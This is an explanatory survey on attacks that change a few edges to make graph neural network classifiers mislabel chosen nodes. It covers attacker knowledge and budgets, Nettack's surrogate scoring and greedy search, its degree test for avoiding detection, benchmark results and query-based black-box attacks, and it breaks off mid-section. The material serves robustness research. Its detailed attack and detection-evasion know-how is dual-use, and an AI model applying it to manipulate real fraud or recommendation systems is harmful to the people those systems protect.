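# Edge-Modification Attacks on Graph Neural Network Node Classifiers: Attacker Knowledge, Budgets and Single-Node Targets

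## How a graph neural network labels a node, and what an edge attacker may know, change and want

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by edges. The nodes may be scientific papers joined by citations, for example, or bank accounts joined by payments. A common task is node classification, in which the model gives each node a label, such as a paper's subject or whether an account is fraudulent. To do this, the model combines the node's own features with those it receives along the edges from nearby nodes. Somebody who can add or remove a few edges can therefore change the label the model gives a node without changing any features.

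*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) presented the first study of such attacks on graphs whose nodes have features. Its method, Nettack, edits a few edges and features so that a model mislabels one chosen node. Later work has produced other attacks, defences, and certificates, which are proofs that no edit within a stated limit changes a prediction. These results depend on different assumptions about the attacker. For example, a fraudster who can make new payments but cannot erase old ones can only add edges, and a model that withstands a dozen deletions may still mislabel a node after two additions.

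### From a graph to a label

A graph with N nodes has an adjacency matrix A, an N × N table in which Aᵢⱼ is 1 if an edge joins nodes i and j and 0 otherwise. When edges have no direction, A is symmetric. A second matrix, X, holds one row of features per node. In Cora, a citation network that many attack studies use, the features record the words in each paper. Kipf and Welling (2016) list 2,708 papers, 5,429 citation links, 1,433 features and seven subject classes for Cora in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. They trained on 20 labelled papers per class and tested on 1,000 others. This was transductive learning, in which the test nodes are in the graph during training, but without their labels. In inductive learning, the test nodes appear only after training.

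Most GNNs work by message passing. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, gave the scheme its general form while predicting properties of molecules, and showed that at least eight earlier models fit it. Each node i holds a vector hᵢ, which starts out as its features. In every round the node collects a message from each neighbour j and then updates its vector:

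mᵢ = Σⱼ M(hᵢ, hⱼ, eᵢⱼ), then hᵢ ← U(hᵢ, mᵢ)

Training fits the message function M and the update function U. The symbol eᵢⱼ stands for any features of the edge between nodes i and j. Gilmer and colleagues pooled the final vectors into one prediction for the whole molecule. In node classification, a classifier instead predicts each node's label from its final vector.

A model must merge a varying number of neighbours into one message. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska, 2025) treats the three common ways to do this: sum, mean and maximum. If a node has neighbours with values 0.6 and 0.4, the sum is 1.0, the mean 0.5 and the maximum 0.6. Adding a neighbour with value −1 lowers the sum and the mean to 0 but leaves the maximum at 0.6. If the attacker instead cuts the edge to the 0.6 neighbour, all three drop to 0.4. An added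 edge that changes a prediction under one rule may therefore do nothing under another, even before accounting for the learned weights.

### The two-layer network and how far it reaches

Kipf and Welling's graph convolutional network (GCN) is among the most popular GNNs and a regular victim in attack studies. With two layers it computes

Z = softmax( Â · ReLU( Â X W₀ ) · W₁ )

Row t of Z holds the probabilities of each class for node t. Training sets the weight matrices W₀ and W₁. ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero, and softmax turns a row of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The matrix Â is A after two adjustments. Every node gets an edge to itself, so that it keeps its own features, and each entry shrinks with the degrees (numbers of edges) of the two nodes it joins. Writing kᵢ for the number of node i's neighbours plus one,

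Âᵢⱼ = 1 / √(kᵢ kⱼ) if i = j or an edge joins i and j, and 0 otherwise.

Written out for a single node t, the formula becomes

Zₜ = softmax( Σᵢ Âₜᵢ · ReLU( Σⱼ Âᵢⱼ Xⱼ W₀ ) · W₁ )

The outer sum has nonzero terms only where i is t or a neighbour of t, and the inner sum only where j is i or a neighbour of i. As long as W₀ and W₁ stay fixed, the features of a node three or more steps from t therefore do not affect t's label. Each extra layer would extend the reach by one step.

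In a two-layer model, a new edge can change the target's scores even if it brings no new features to the target, because Â depends on node degrees. For example, suppose node j is two hops from the target, with kⱼ = 2, and is joined to a neighbour i of the target with kᵢ = 3. The features of j arrive at i with weight 1/√6, about 0.41. If an attacker links j to a node more than two hops from the target, kⱼ rises to 3 and the weight falls to 1/3. The new node's features don't reach the target, but the target's scores still change. Under plain mean aggregation, only edges at the target and its direct neighbours affect the scores, because the divisor is the degree of the receiving node alone.

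The two-hop limit applies to the graph after the edit, so adding one edge from the target to a remote node makes that node a neighbour and brings its own neighbours within two hops. Not all GNNs have this limit. In *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations*, Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019) study a model that weights nodes by personalised PageRank. A node's weight is the share of time that a random walker spends there if it keeps restarting at the target, so any node the walker can reach has some influence.

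### What the attacker knows

A claim that a model is robust needs a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, can change and wants. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (Dai, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) calls these three parts knowledge, capability and goal, and sorts the literature by them. *AuditVotes* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) specifies all three for a robustness certificate. The attacker knows the whole graph, the features and the classifier, can add and delete limited numbers of edges among existing nodes after training, and wants to change the label the classifier gives one node.

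*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2020) sorts attackers into three grades by what they know. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters, the training data and the labels. A gray-box attacker lacks the parameters but has the training labels, which it can use to train a surrogate, a stand-in model that it attacks in place of the real one. A black-box attacker has neither the parameters nor the training labels, but it may see the graph and query the model for its outputs.

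The meanings of "gray-box" and "black-box" vary widely between papers. Jin and colleagues classify Nettack as gray-box, as does *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (2026). Dai and colleagues, who use only two categories, classify the same attack as black-box. The gray-box attacker in *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) doesn't even know the victim model's architecture, while the black-box attacker in *Blackknife* (2026) never sees the victim model's outputs. Listing what the attacker has is more informative than using these labels, since several levels of access are possible between full access and no queries.

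The result of an attack experiment depends on what the attacker knows. A gray-box attack may fail simply because its surrogate model is a poor match for the victim model, and a better-informed attacker might succeed with the same number of edits. A certificate does not depend on the attacker's knowledge, because it covers every graph the attacker could produce, including the one a fully informed attacker would pick.

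### Which edges may change, and how many

Edge modification keeps the set of nodes fixed, whereas node injection adds new nodes that the attacker controls and connects them to the graph (*JANUS*, 2025). Injection needs more limits because the attacker also chooses the new nodes' features. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) sets separate budgets for nodes, edges per injected node, and features. Dai and colleagues consider injection more practical than edge modification in online commerce, where opening a fake account is easier than hacking a real one.

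An edge edit changes the adjacency matrix A. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) writes the edited matrix as A + M, where an entry of M is 1 for an added edge, −1 for a removed edge and 0 for an unchanged pair. A threat model specifies which entries of M may be nonzero. Zügner and colleagues require every changed edge to have at least one end in a set of attacker nodes. The target is the only attacker node in a direct attack, while an influencer attack excludes the target from the set and uses other nodes. Read literally, their rule still lets an influencer attach itself to the target, so a strict version must also forbid changes to any edge at the target. Certificates often use a list of "fragile" edges, the pairs that an attacker controls.

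Next comes the number of changes. For an edited matrix A′, let add(A′) be the number of new edges and rem(A′) the number of deleted ones, with each undirected edge counted once. A shared budget D puts one limit on the total:

S(D) = { A′ : add(A′) + rem(A′) ≤ D }

The budget of Zügner and colleagues is of this kind, though it counts feature changes too. Separate budgets (a, d) limit additions and removals independently:

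B(a, d) = { A′ : add(A′) ≤ a and rem(A′) ≤ d }

Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, define this set for general binary data, and Lai and colleagues use it for edges. Both S(D) and B(a, d) are global, since they limit changes across the whole graph. A local budget gives each node i its own limit bᵢ:

L(b) = { A′ : at most bᵢ edges change at node i, for every i }

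Many threat models impose both a local and a global budget. Adding a local limit to a global one can only shrink the set of graphs the attacker may produce, so an attacker with only the global budget is stronger. In directed graphs, Bojchevski and Günnemann count a changed edge toward the local budget of the node it leaves, while Liu and colleagues count it toward that of the node it enters. In undirected graphs, a changed edge counts at both ends.

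Shared and separate budgets have an exact relation, which Bojchevski and colleagues use to turn guarantees of one kind into the other:

S(D) = B(0, D) ∪ B(1, D − 1) ∪ … ∪ B(D, 0)

The left side lies within the right because any A′ in S(D) with p additions and q removals has p + q ≤ D, so q ≤ D − p and A′ belongs to B(p, D − p). Conversely, a graph in B(a, d) with a + d = D has at most a additions and d removals, hence at most D changes in total. A certificate for a shared budget of 5 therefore requires six certificates with separate limits, from five removals and no additions to five additions and no removals. A certificate for one pair (a, d) covers a shared budget only up to the smaller of a and d, so a proof against 20 additions and no removals gives no guarantee against a single removal.

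In a sparse graph such as Cora, an attacker also has far more possible additions than removals. Cora's 2,708 nodes form 3,665,278 pairs, and only 5,429 of them have an edge by Kipf and Welling's count. A direct attacker whose target has four neighbours can choose among four removals and 2,703 additions. An attacker who can make two edits anywhere in the graph has about 6.7 trillion possible combinations.

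Some attacks pair each edge removal with an addition. *Blackknife* works on graphs with several types of node and edge, and each of its operations removes one edge and adds another of the same type, so that the target's degree stays the same. Its budget c counts these pairs, so an attacker with c = 1 changes two edges.

### What counts as success

The classification margin measures how close a node is to a wrong label. If sₜ(c) is the model's score for class c at node t, and y is the correct class, the margin is

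mₜ = sₜ(y) − max over c ≠ y of sₜ(c)

A positive margin means that the model labels the node correctly, and a negative margin means that it labels the node incorrectly. Papers compute margins from raw scores, probabilities or log-probabilities, a choice that affects the margin's size but not its sign. Some papers define y as the class that the model predicted on the clean graph instead of the true class. The two definitions agree for nodes that the model labels correctly on the clean graph. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, attack only such nodes.

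An attacker looks for a graph in the allowed set with a negative margin. Bojchevski and Günnemann define the worst-case margin as the smallest margin over the whole set; if it is above zero, the node is certifiably robust. One successful edit shows that the node is not robust, but Liu and colleagues stress that a failed search does not prove robustness, because the attack may have missed an edit that works.

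The word "targeted" has two meanings in this literature. In node classification, it usually describes an attack on chosen nodes rather than one that lowers accuracy across the graph, and Jin and colleagues define it that way in their survey. For the classification of whole graphs, however, they call an attack targeted if it forces a specific label. *Blackknife* applies this second meaning to nodes, calling its attack on a single chosen node untargeted because any wrong label counts as success.

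An attacker chooses separately how many nodes to target and whether to force a particular wrong label or accept any. Suppose a node's scores for three classes are 2.0, 1.2 and 0.1, the first class is correct, and an edit changes the scores to 1.0, 1.3 and 0.2. The margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring other class falls from 0.8 to −0.3, so the attack succeeds if the attacker wanted any wrong label but fails if it wanted the third. Forcing a chosen wrong label always causes a misclassification, but a misclassification is certain to give the chosen label only when there are two classes, as in a detector that separates fraud from everything else.

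### Before or after training

A test-time attack, also called evasion, changes the graph after training and leaves the model's weights unchanged. A training-time attack, or poisoning, changes the graph before training, so the model learns its weights from the altered version. Poisoning makes the attacker's search harder because every candidate edit leads to different weights. The two-hop argument also fails, since an edge far from the target can alter what the model learns from some labelled node, and the model uses the new weights to classify every node.

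Zügner and colleagues argued that test-time attacks are unrealistic in the transductive setting, where the test nodes are part of the training graph and the model would have to be retrained on the manipulated data. Lai and colleagues, who study test-time attacks, keep test and validation nodes out of the training graph. Transductive experiments with fixed weights remain common, and researchers can measure the effect of the same edit both with fixed weights and after retraining. Ngo and colleagues computed each edit, recorded the victim model's prediction, then retrained the model on the edited graph and recorded its prediction again.

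In one benchmark, Nettack changed a single edge per target and made an undefended GCN mislabel 29.6% of the targets on the Cora citation network at test time and 33.5% after retraining. On Citeseer, another citation network, it made the GCN mislabel 28.1% and 36.4%. These rates don't describe ordinary nodes, because only ten of the 50 targets in each run were drawn at random. The other 40 were the ten nodes with the highest degree, the ten with the lowest, the ten with the largest margin and the ten with the smallest. Retraining alone may also flip a node whose margin was close to zero, so the changed edge may not account for the entire increase after retraining.

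### A worked example

A small example shows how much an attack's success depends on the budget. Each node has a fixed score, and the classifier labels a node by the sign of the mean score over that node and its neighbours. The target scores 0.2, and its two neighbours score 0.6 and 0.4. All other nodes, the outsiders, score −1. On the clean graph, the target's mean is (0.2 + 0.6 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.4, so its label is positive. The positive class takes the mean as its score and the negative class takes 0, so the margin equals the mean.

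Adding one edge to an outsider lowers the mean score to (1.2 − 1) / 4 = 0.05, which doesn't change the label. Removing both existing edges leaves only the target's own score of 0.2, which doesn't change it either. Adding two edges to outsiders gives a mean of (1.2 − 2) / 5 = −0.16, which flips the label. Adding one edge and removing the 0.6 neighbour also flips it, because the mean becomes (0.2 + 0.4 − 1) / 3 = −0.13. The grid shows the lowest mean the attacker can reach, with additions increasing to the right and removals increasing upwards.

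| Removals | 0 additions | 1 addition | 2 additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20, holds | −0.40, flips | −0.60, flips |
| 1 | 0.30, holds | −0.13, flips | −0.35, flips |
| 0 | 0.40, holds | 0.05, holds | −0.16, flips |

Under a shared budget, the node is robust to one edit but not to two. Separate budgets, written as (additions, removals), show that removals alone never succeed, because the node is robust under (0, 2) and the target has only two edges to remove. The node is also robust under (1, 0). A shared budget of 2 allows (0, 2), (1, 1) or (2, 0), and the attacker succeeds under the last two. A degree-preserving swap of the *Blackknife* kind, which removes one edge and adds another, succeeds with a single operation.

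If a local budget allows at most one edge change at the target, the label stays the same however many edges the attacker changes elsewhere, because this classifier uses information only from nodes within one hop of the target.

Suppose the model averages twice, and that the two neighbours and the outsiders have no other edges. The target's clean score is then 0.37. Adding two edges from the target to outsiders lowers it to −0.05. An influencer attack, which changes no edge at the target, can now succeed too, but it needs three new edges. Attaching two outsiders to the 0.6 neighbour and one to the 0.4 neighbour lowers the target's score to −0.01. The local limit that protected the target under one round of averaging now protects it only if the neighbours have limits as well.

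With node injection, the attacker would not be limited to outsiders with a score of −1. In the single-round model, one injected neighbour with any score below −1.2 flips the label by itself, so the outcome depends on the feature budget, which a pure edge attack does not have.

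## Nettack: a single target node and a shared budget

Many edge attacks still follow the single-target set-up that Zügner and colleagues introduced with Nettack in 2018. After their attack, the classifier mislabelled almost every target, but they gave the attacker a generous budget and access to the target's own edges. A 2026 benchmark with smaller budgets found much lower success rates for the same attack.

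### The optimisation problem

Let t be the target and y its original label, which can be either the true label or the model's prediction on the clean graph. On an edited graph with edges A′ and features X′, a GNN with weights θ computes the class probabilities f(A′, X′; θ). The attacker looks for the allowed graph that solves

maximise over (A′, X′): max over c ≠ y of [ ln Zₜ(c) − ln Zₜ(y) ]

where Z = f(A′, X′; θ′) and θ′ = argmin over θ of L(θ; A′, X′)

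The attacker minimises the classification margin, computed from log-probabilities, by maximising its negative. Any wrong label counts, because the inner maximum is taken over all classes other than y.

L is the training loss, so θ′ is the set of weights the model learns from the edited graph. Scoring even one candidate edit exactly would require training a new model. This makes the attack a bilevel problem, meaning that one optimisation is nested inside another. In the test-time version, the weights come from the clean graph and stay fixed, so there is no inner optimisation.

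Nettack avoids the bilevel problem by approximation. Zügner and Günnemann (2019) later tackled it directly in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*. They treated the graph as a hyperparameter, a setting tuned outside the training process, and computed how changes to the graph affect the result of training.

### Direct and influencer attacks

A direct attacker controls the target node. In their conference slides, Zügner and colleagues give as examples buying followers, which adds edges, and unfollowing untrusted users, which removes them. An influencer attacker controls other nodes, for instance by hijacking the accounts of the target's friends or setting up a link farm. Influencer attacks are possible because a GNN's prediction for one node depends on other nodes, whereas a classifier that treats every example separately can't be attacked this way at test time.

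For the influencer experiments, Zügner and colleagues randomly picked five of the target's neighbours as attacker nodes. Their rule doesn't forbid changes to the target's own edges, so these neighbours could also cut their links to it.

### A budget of the target's degree plus two

Zügner and colleagues set the budget at D = dₜ + 2, where dₜ is the target's degree, or number of edges. They let the budget grow with degree because high-degree nodes are harder to attack. In a GCN, each neighbour's weight shrinks as the target gains neighbours, so one fake edge has less effect on a node with 50 edges than on a node with two.

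This shared budget is large enough for a direct attacker to replace the target's neighbourhood by cutting all dₜ edges and adding two new ones. If the attacker uses the whole budget to add edges, the target ends up with dₜ + 2 fake neighbours and dₜ real ones. The fake neighbours are then in the majority even if the target's own features are counted with those of the real neighbours.

The number of changes therefore differs a lot between graphs. Cora-ML, a version of the Cora citation network, has 2,810 nodes and 7,981 edges according to the paper. The average node has 5.7 edges, which gives a budget of about eight changes. In PolBlogs, a network of political blogs with 1,222 nodes and 16,714 edges, the average degree is 27 and the corresponding budget is 29. (The conference slides list a smaller Cora-ML, with 2,485 nodes and 5,069 edges.)

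### The linear surrogate

Nettack's attacker knows the whole graph, all the features and the training labels, but does not know the victim model's weights and never queries the model. Zügner and colleagues assume full data because they consider it suitable for a worst-case analysis, and they also test attackers who see only part of the graph.

In place of the victim, Nettack attacks a simplified GCN that it trains itself. The simplification is to remove the ReLU between the two layers. Without it, the two weight matrices multiply into one matrix W, and the model becomes

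Z = softmax( Â² X W )

The target still receives features from up to two hops away, but the scores are now linear in the features. Softmax also drops out of the attacker's objective. It subtracts the same amount from the log-score of every class at a node, so it has no effect on the difference between two classes. What remains is the surrogate loss:

Lₛ = max over c ≠ y of [Â² X W]ₜ,c − [Â² X W]ₜ,y

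Nettack trains the surrogate's weights W once, on the clean graph, and holds them fixed while it searches for edits. The search is therefore a test-time attack on the surrogate, although Zügner and colleagues evaluate the edits by retraining other models on the edited graph. Edits chosen this way are not guaranteed to remain effective after retraining, so experiments have to test whether they do.

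### Scoring one edge flip

To score a candidate edge, Nettack computes what Lₛ would be after flipping it (adding the edge if it is absent, removing it if it is present). The product XW doesn't depend on the edges, so Nettack computes it once and recomputes only row t of Â² for each candidate.

Each entry of that row has a simple form. Let ã be the adjacency matrix with an edge from every node to itself, and let kᵢ be the number of node i's neighbours plus one, as before. Then

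[Â²]ₜᵥ = Sₜᵥ / √(kₜ kᵥ), with Sₜᵥ = Σᵢ ãₜᵢ ãᵢᵥ / kᵢ

The sum runs over all two-step routes from t to v, including those that stay in place for one step, and a route through node i counts 1/kᵢ. Flipping the edge between nodes m and n changes only the degrees of m and n and the entry ãₘₙ. These appear only in the terms with i = m or i = n, so

S′ₜᵥ = Sₜᵥ − (old terms for i = m and i = n) + (new terms for i = m and i = n)

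Dividing by the new √(k′ₜ k′ᵥ) gives the updated entry. The number of operations does not depend on the size of the graph. Zügner and colleagues write out the self-edges separately in their theorem, but the result is the same.

The formula also shows why influencer attacks are weaker. Suppose the target t has four neighbours, so kₜ = 5, and the attacker adds an edge to a node v that then has kᵥ = 3. If the edge links v directly to t, kₜ rises to 6. There are two routes from t to v, one using the self-loop at t and the other the self-loop at v, so v's weight is (1/6 + 1/3) / √18 = 0.118. If the edge instead links v to a neighbour i of the target, and kᵢ rises from 5 to 6, there is only one route and the weight is (1/6) / √15 = 0.043, a little over a third as much.

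### The greedy loop

Finding the best combination of edits is still intractable, because the number of combinations explodes. Nettack chooses one edit at a time:

1. Train the surrogate on the clean graph.
2. List every edge flip that touches an attacker node and passes the degree test described below.
3. Score each flip with the constant-time update, and score the allowed feature changes too.
4. Make the single change with the highest score.
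5. Repeat from step 2 until the budget is used up.

In a direct attack on a Cora-ML target node with five edges and a budget of seven edits, each round has at most 2,809 candidate edges, so the greedy search computes fewer than 20,000 edge scores in total. An exhaustive search would compare about 2.7 × 10²⁰ sets of seven edges. But the greedy search may miss a pair of edits that work well only together.

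The small graph from the earlier worked example also shows the loop at work, with values of 0.2 for the target, 0.6 and 0.4 for its neighbours and −1 for outsiders. The target's two edges are again the only ones. There are two classes, and a node's value is its score in XW for the correct class minus its score for the other. The surrogate's margin is then the sum of these values, weighted by row t of Â². On the clean graph it is

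0.444 × 0.2 + 0.340 × 0.6 + 0.340 × 0.4 = 0.43

In the first round, cutting the 0.4 neighbour would lower the margin to 0.40, and cutting the 0.6 neighbour would lower it to 0.30. Adding an edge to an outsider lowers it to 0.09, so Nettack makes that change. For each real neighbour, the new edge also reduces the route that waits at the target from 1/3 to 1/4, and the neighbour's weight from 0.340 to 0.265.

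In the second round, linking the target to another outsider lowers the margin to −0.13, slightly below the −0.12 from cutting the 0.6 neighbour. The surrogate's label has now flipped, but the target's budget is four changes, so Nettack makes two more. These push the margin further below zero, leaving some room for differences between the surrogate and the real victim.

### What the degree test adds to a count

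An attack that stays within its budget can still leave visible traces. Zügner and colleagues therefore require the edited graph to have nearly the same degree distribution as the original. In many real networks, the share of nodes with degree d falls roughly as a power law, d^(−α). For n nodes with degrees of at least d_min, they estimate the exponent α and the log-likelihood ℓ as

α ≈ 1 + n / Σ ln( dᵢ / (d_min − ½) )

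ℓ = n ln α + n α ln d_min − (α + 1) Σ ln dᵢ

They do this for the clean graph, for the edited graph, and for the two sets of degrees pooled together. The test statistic is

Λ = 2 (ℓ_clean + ℓ_edited − ℓ_pooled)

Λ is zero if one power law describes both graphs as well as two separate ones would. Nettack accepts a flip only if Λ stays below about 0.004. A conventional test at the 5% level would detect a difference only above 3.84, almost a thousand times higher. Zügner and colleagues chose the strict limit, reasoning that someone checking for tampering would rather investigate many false alarms than miss a real attack. The original formula for ℓ had a plus sign where it needed a minus. Zügner and colleagues note the error on their project page and say that the paper's online version and the code are correct as of December 2021.

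The test is designed so that two independent samples from the same power law would fail it 95% of the time. An edited graph passes far more easily than that rate suggests, because it is not an independent sample and shares nearly all its degrees with the original.

Two attacks with the same number of edits can have different values of Λ, because the statistic depends on the sum of the log-degrees. Adding an edge to a node with two edges raises the sum by ln(3/2), or 0.41, while adding one to a node with 20 edges raises it by only 0.05. The test therefore constrains new edges to low-degree nodes most, and these edges also carry the most weight in a GCN. Removing edges lowers the sum, so an attacker can offset additions with deletions. The test compares distributions over the whole graph and does not separately limit the target's degree. It also does not show that the target's true label is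 still correct after the edits, a question that later researchers took up.

When Nettack changes features, it may add a word to a paper only if that word already occurs elsewhere in the data with words the paper contains.

### Results on retrained models

The experiments used Cora-ML, PolBlogs and CiteSeer, a second citation network. In each of five random splits, 20% of the nodes had labels, half of them for training and half for validation. Zügner and colleagues chose 40 targets from the test nodes that the surrogate labelled correctly: the ten with the largest margin, the ten with the smallest, and 20 at random. After each attack, they trained the victim model on the edited graph, ten times according to the slides.

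The table compares Nettack with two other direct attacks by the share of targets that a retrained GCN still labelled correctly. The gradient baseline picks edges using the gradient of the loss, and random insertion links the target to random nodes from other classes.

| Attack | Cora-ML | CiteSeer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean graph) | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Nettack, direct | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
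| Gradient baseline, direct | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| Random insertion, direct | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Nettack, influencer | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.86 |

On Cora-ML, the gradient baseline did almost as much damage as Nettack, so scoring each flip exactly added little. Exact scoring mattered much more on PolBlogs, where the gradient baseline did worse than random insertion. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in an edge's value, but a real edit adds or removes the whole edge. Zügner and colleagues show cases in which the gradient has the wrong sign.

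On all three graphs, random edges at the target fooled the GCN more often than Nettack's optimised edits at neighbouring nodes. An attacker who can't modify the target directly therefore has a much harder task, even with full knowledge of the graph and the same number of edits.

The edits also worked against models less similar to the surrogate. Column Network (CLN), another neural network for graphs, still labelled 17% of the targets correctly on Cora-ML, 20% on CiteSeer and 47% on PolBlogs. DeepWalk represents each node by the random walks that pass through it and ignores node features. With a simple classifier on top, it labelled only 2%, 1% and 6% of the targets correctly on the same datasets. This low accuracy suggests that the edits changed the targets' surroundings enough to cause errors even in methods that have little in common with a GCN.

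These DeepWalk results, and the PolBlogs results for all models, are the clearest evidence of the effect of changing edges alone. Zügner and colleagues changed only edges when they attacked DeepWalk, and PolBlogs has no node features. In the GCN and CLN experiments on the two citation networks, Nettack could use part of its budget to change word features.

Some figures changed between publications. In the 2018 table, DeepWalk labels 63% of the PolBlogs targets correctly on the clean graph and 91% after the influencer attack, which would mean the attack improved accuracy. In a 2019 summary, Zügner and colleagues give 93% for the clean graph. They also change the influencer result for the GCN on Cora-ML from 0.67 to 0.64.

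### Fixed weights

All these figures describe training-time attacks. Zügner and colleagues also compared training-time and test-time attacks on the GCN for Cora, with the test-time attacks keeping the weights learned on the clean graph. They plot each target's margin but give no percentages. Direct attacks succeeded on almost every target, with or without retraining. Influencer attacks were harder but worked in both cases.

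The similarity supports Nettack's main shortcut, which is to choose edits against fixed weights on the assumption that they will still work after retraining. Ngo and colleagues report results for much smaller attacks, with one edit per target. Across three citation networks, Nettack made four undefended GNNs mislabel an average of 27.8% of the targets at test time and 32.5% after retraining.

### High-degree targets

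Zügner and colleagues also broke down the share of correctly labelled targets by the number of edges at the target.

| Edges at the target | Correct on the clean graph | Correct after Nettack |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 87.8% | 0.3% |
| 6–10 | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| 11–20 | 100% | 1.4% |
| 21–100 | 100% | 3.6% |
| over 100 | 100% | 5% |

"Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data" concludes that high-degree nodes are slightly harder to attack. But the budget in this experiment was the target's degree plus two, so a target with three edges faced five changes and one with 100 edges faced 102. The table therefore shows that an attacker who can make more changes than the target has edges nearly always succeeds, but not how well a high-degree node withstands a fixed number of changes.

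Ngo and colleagues gave every target the same budget, from one to five edits. Averaged over seven attacks on undefended models, the misclassification rates for high-degree nodes ranged from only 5% to 28%, while low-degree nodes remained vulnerable. Whether having many neighbours protects a node therefore depends on whether the attacker's budget grows with the number of neighbours. A fixed budget suits an attacker who pays for each fake edge, while a budget of dₜ + 2 gives the attacker more edges for high-degree nodes, where each edge has less effect.

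### Attackers who see part of the graph

To test attackers with less data, Zügner and colleagues gave Nettack only part of the Cora graph. They started from the target's neighbours, then added nodes two steps away, and so on, until they had the desired share of the graph. Nettack used only this part to train its surrogate and choose its edits. The researchers then made the same edits in the full graph and trained a GCN on it.

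A direct attacker who saw only 10% of the graph could lower the margin significantly, although one who saw the full graph needed fewer edits. Influencer attackers needed to see about 75% of the graph and make many more edits. The plot for influencer attacks extends to 100 changes, compared with ten for direct attacks.

The 10% consisted of the nodes closest to the target, about 280 of the graph's 2,810, which have the most influence on its label. The result applies to an attacker who can explore outwards from the target, such as a user who can browse a friend's contacts. It is weak evidence about an attacker who has a random tenth of the network and may be missing most of the target's neighbours.

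### The set-up in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the single target and the limit on edits, but often without the other parts of the 2018 design. Fang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks*, credit Nettack with first showing that small changes can deceive GNNs. Their attack also tries to get one node mislabelled, but it runs at test time against fixed weights and can only add edges. Its budget is the number of edges added, and it has no degree test.

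Fang and colleagues also measure damage differently, as the model's probability for the correct class after the attack minus its probability before. A fall from 0.95 to 0.60 counts as damage by this measure, even though the label doesn't change. Nettack's measure, the margin, shows directly whether the label has flipped.

Their method ranks possible new edges without trying each one on the model. For a target u and a possible neighbour v, where |Nᵤ| and |Nᵥ| count each node's neighbours and the node itself, they define the noise of the new edge as

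LN(u, v) = DIS(u, v) / √( (|Nᵤ| + 1)(|Nᵥ| + 1) )

DIS measures the difference between the GNN's representations of the two nodes. The denominator is the GCN's usual weighting after the new edge has raised both nodes' edge counts by one. The most harmful partner is therefore a node that differs strongly from the target and has few edges. This is consistent with Nettack's surrogate, but without the degree test nothing discourages the attacker from choosing such nodes. Fang and colleagues limit their analysis to homophilic graphs, in which connected nodes tend to share a label.

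Ngo and colleagues (2026) describe Nettack's selection of 40 targets as a de facto standard and criticise it for ignoring degree. Small graphs such as Cora have few high-degree nodes, so random selection rarely picks them. Attacks succeeded much less often when Ngo and colleagues chose targets by degree than when they chose them by margin or at random. They conclude that evaluations ignoring degree overstate both the strength of attacks and the fragility of GNNs.

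Nettack remains competitive on homophilic graphs. With budgets of two to five edits at test time, it had the highest misclassification rate in 36 of 48 comparisons of attacks on undefended models. It did badly on Squirrel and Chameleon, two heterophilic graphs, in which connected nodes often have different labels. One Nettack edit at test time made a GCN mislabel 1.9% of the targets on Squirrel and 3.1% on Chameleon, while a gradient attack reached 62.4% on both. A GCN that withstands Nettack on such a graph may therefore still be easy to attack by changing a single edge.

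Nettack's running time grows with the number of nodes, because the attack can connect the target to almost any of them. Ngo and colleagues also tested attacks on a citation network with 169,343 nodes, allowing each run up to 120 hours. Only three of the attacks completed the evaluation, and Nettack was not one of them.

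## Attacking with less knowledge: from full access to no queries

Nettack's attacker has the whole graph and the training labels but no access to the victim model. A real attacker might be able to query the model, or might see only a small part of the graph. *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2018) ranked attackers by their access to the model. Later researchers also limited how much of the graph the attacker can see, which nodes it can access and how often it can query the model.

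### Four levels of access

A query here means submitting an edited graph and reading the model's prediction for the target. Dai and colleagues define four levels of attacker access, from most to least, and match a method to each.

| Level | What the attacker gets from the model | Method |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | Everything, including gradients | GradArgmax |
| Black-box with confidence | Class scores for any graph it submits | GeneticAlg |
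| Black-box with labels only | The predicted label for any graph it submits | RL-S2V |
| Restricted black-box | Answers for some nodes, but not for those it must attack | RL-S2V, trained on the other nodes |

The ranking concerns only the model. At all four levels the attacker has the graph and its features, and attacks at test time.

GradArgmax treats each entry of the adjacency matrix as a number that can vary continuously. It computes the derivative of the loss L at the target with respect to every entry, including pairs of nodes that have no edge:

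add edge (u, v) if ∂L/∂Aᵤᵥ > 0, remove it if ∂L/∂Aᵤᵥ < 0

The attack makes the change with the largest derivative in absolute value, then repeats until the budget runs out. The amount of computation grows with the square of the number of nodes. The largest graph in the experiments has 2.4 million nodes, which form about 2.8 trillion pairs.

GeneticAlg starts with 100 edited versions of the graph and improves them over ten rounds. Each round, it scores every version by the model's loss on the target and favours the best ones as parents. A new version keeps the edges that both parents have, plus a random selection of the edges that only one of them has. Random mutations then move one end of a changed edge to another node. The method needs confidence scores because labels alone can't be used to rank the unsuccessful versions. Scoring 100 versions in ten rounds takes about 1,000 queries per target.

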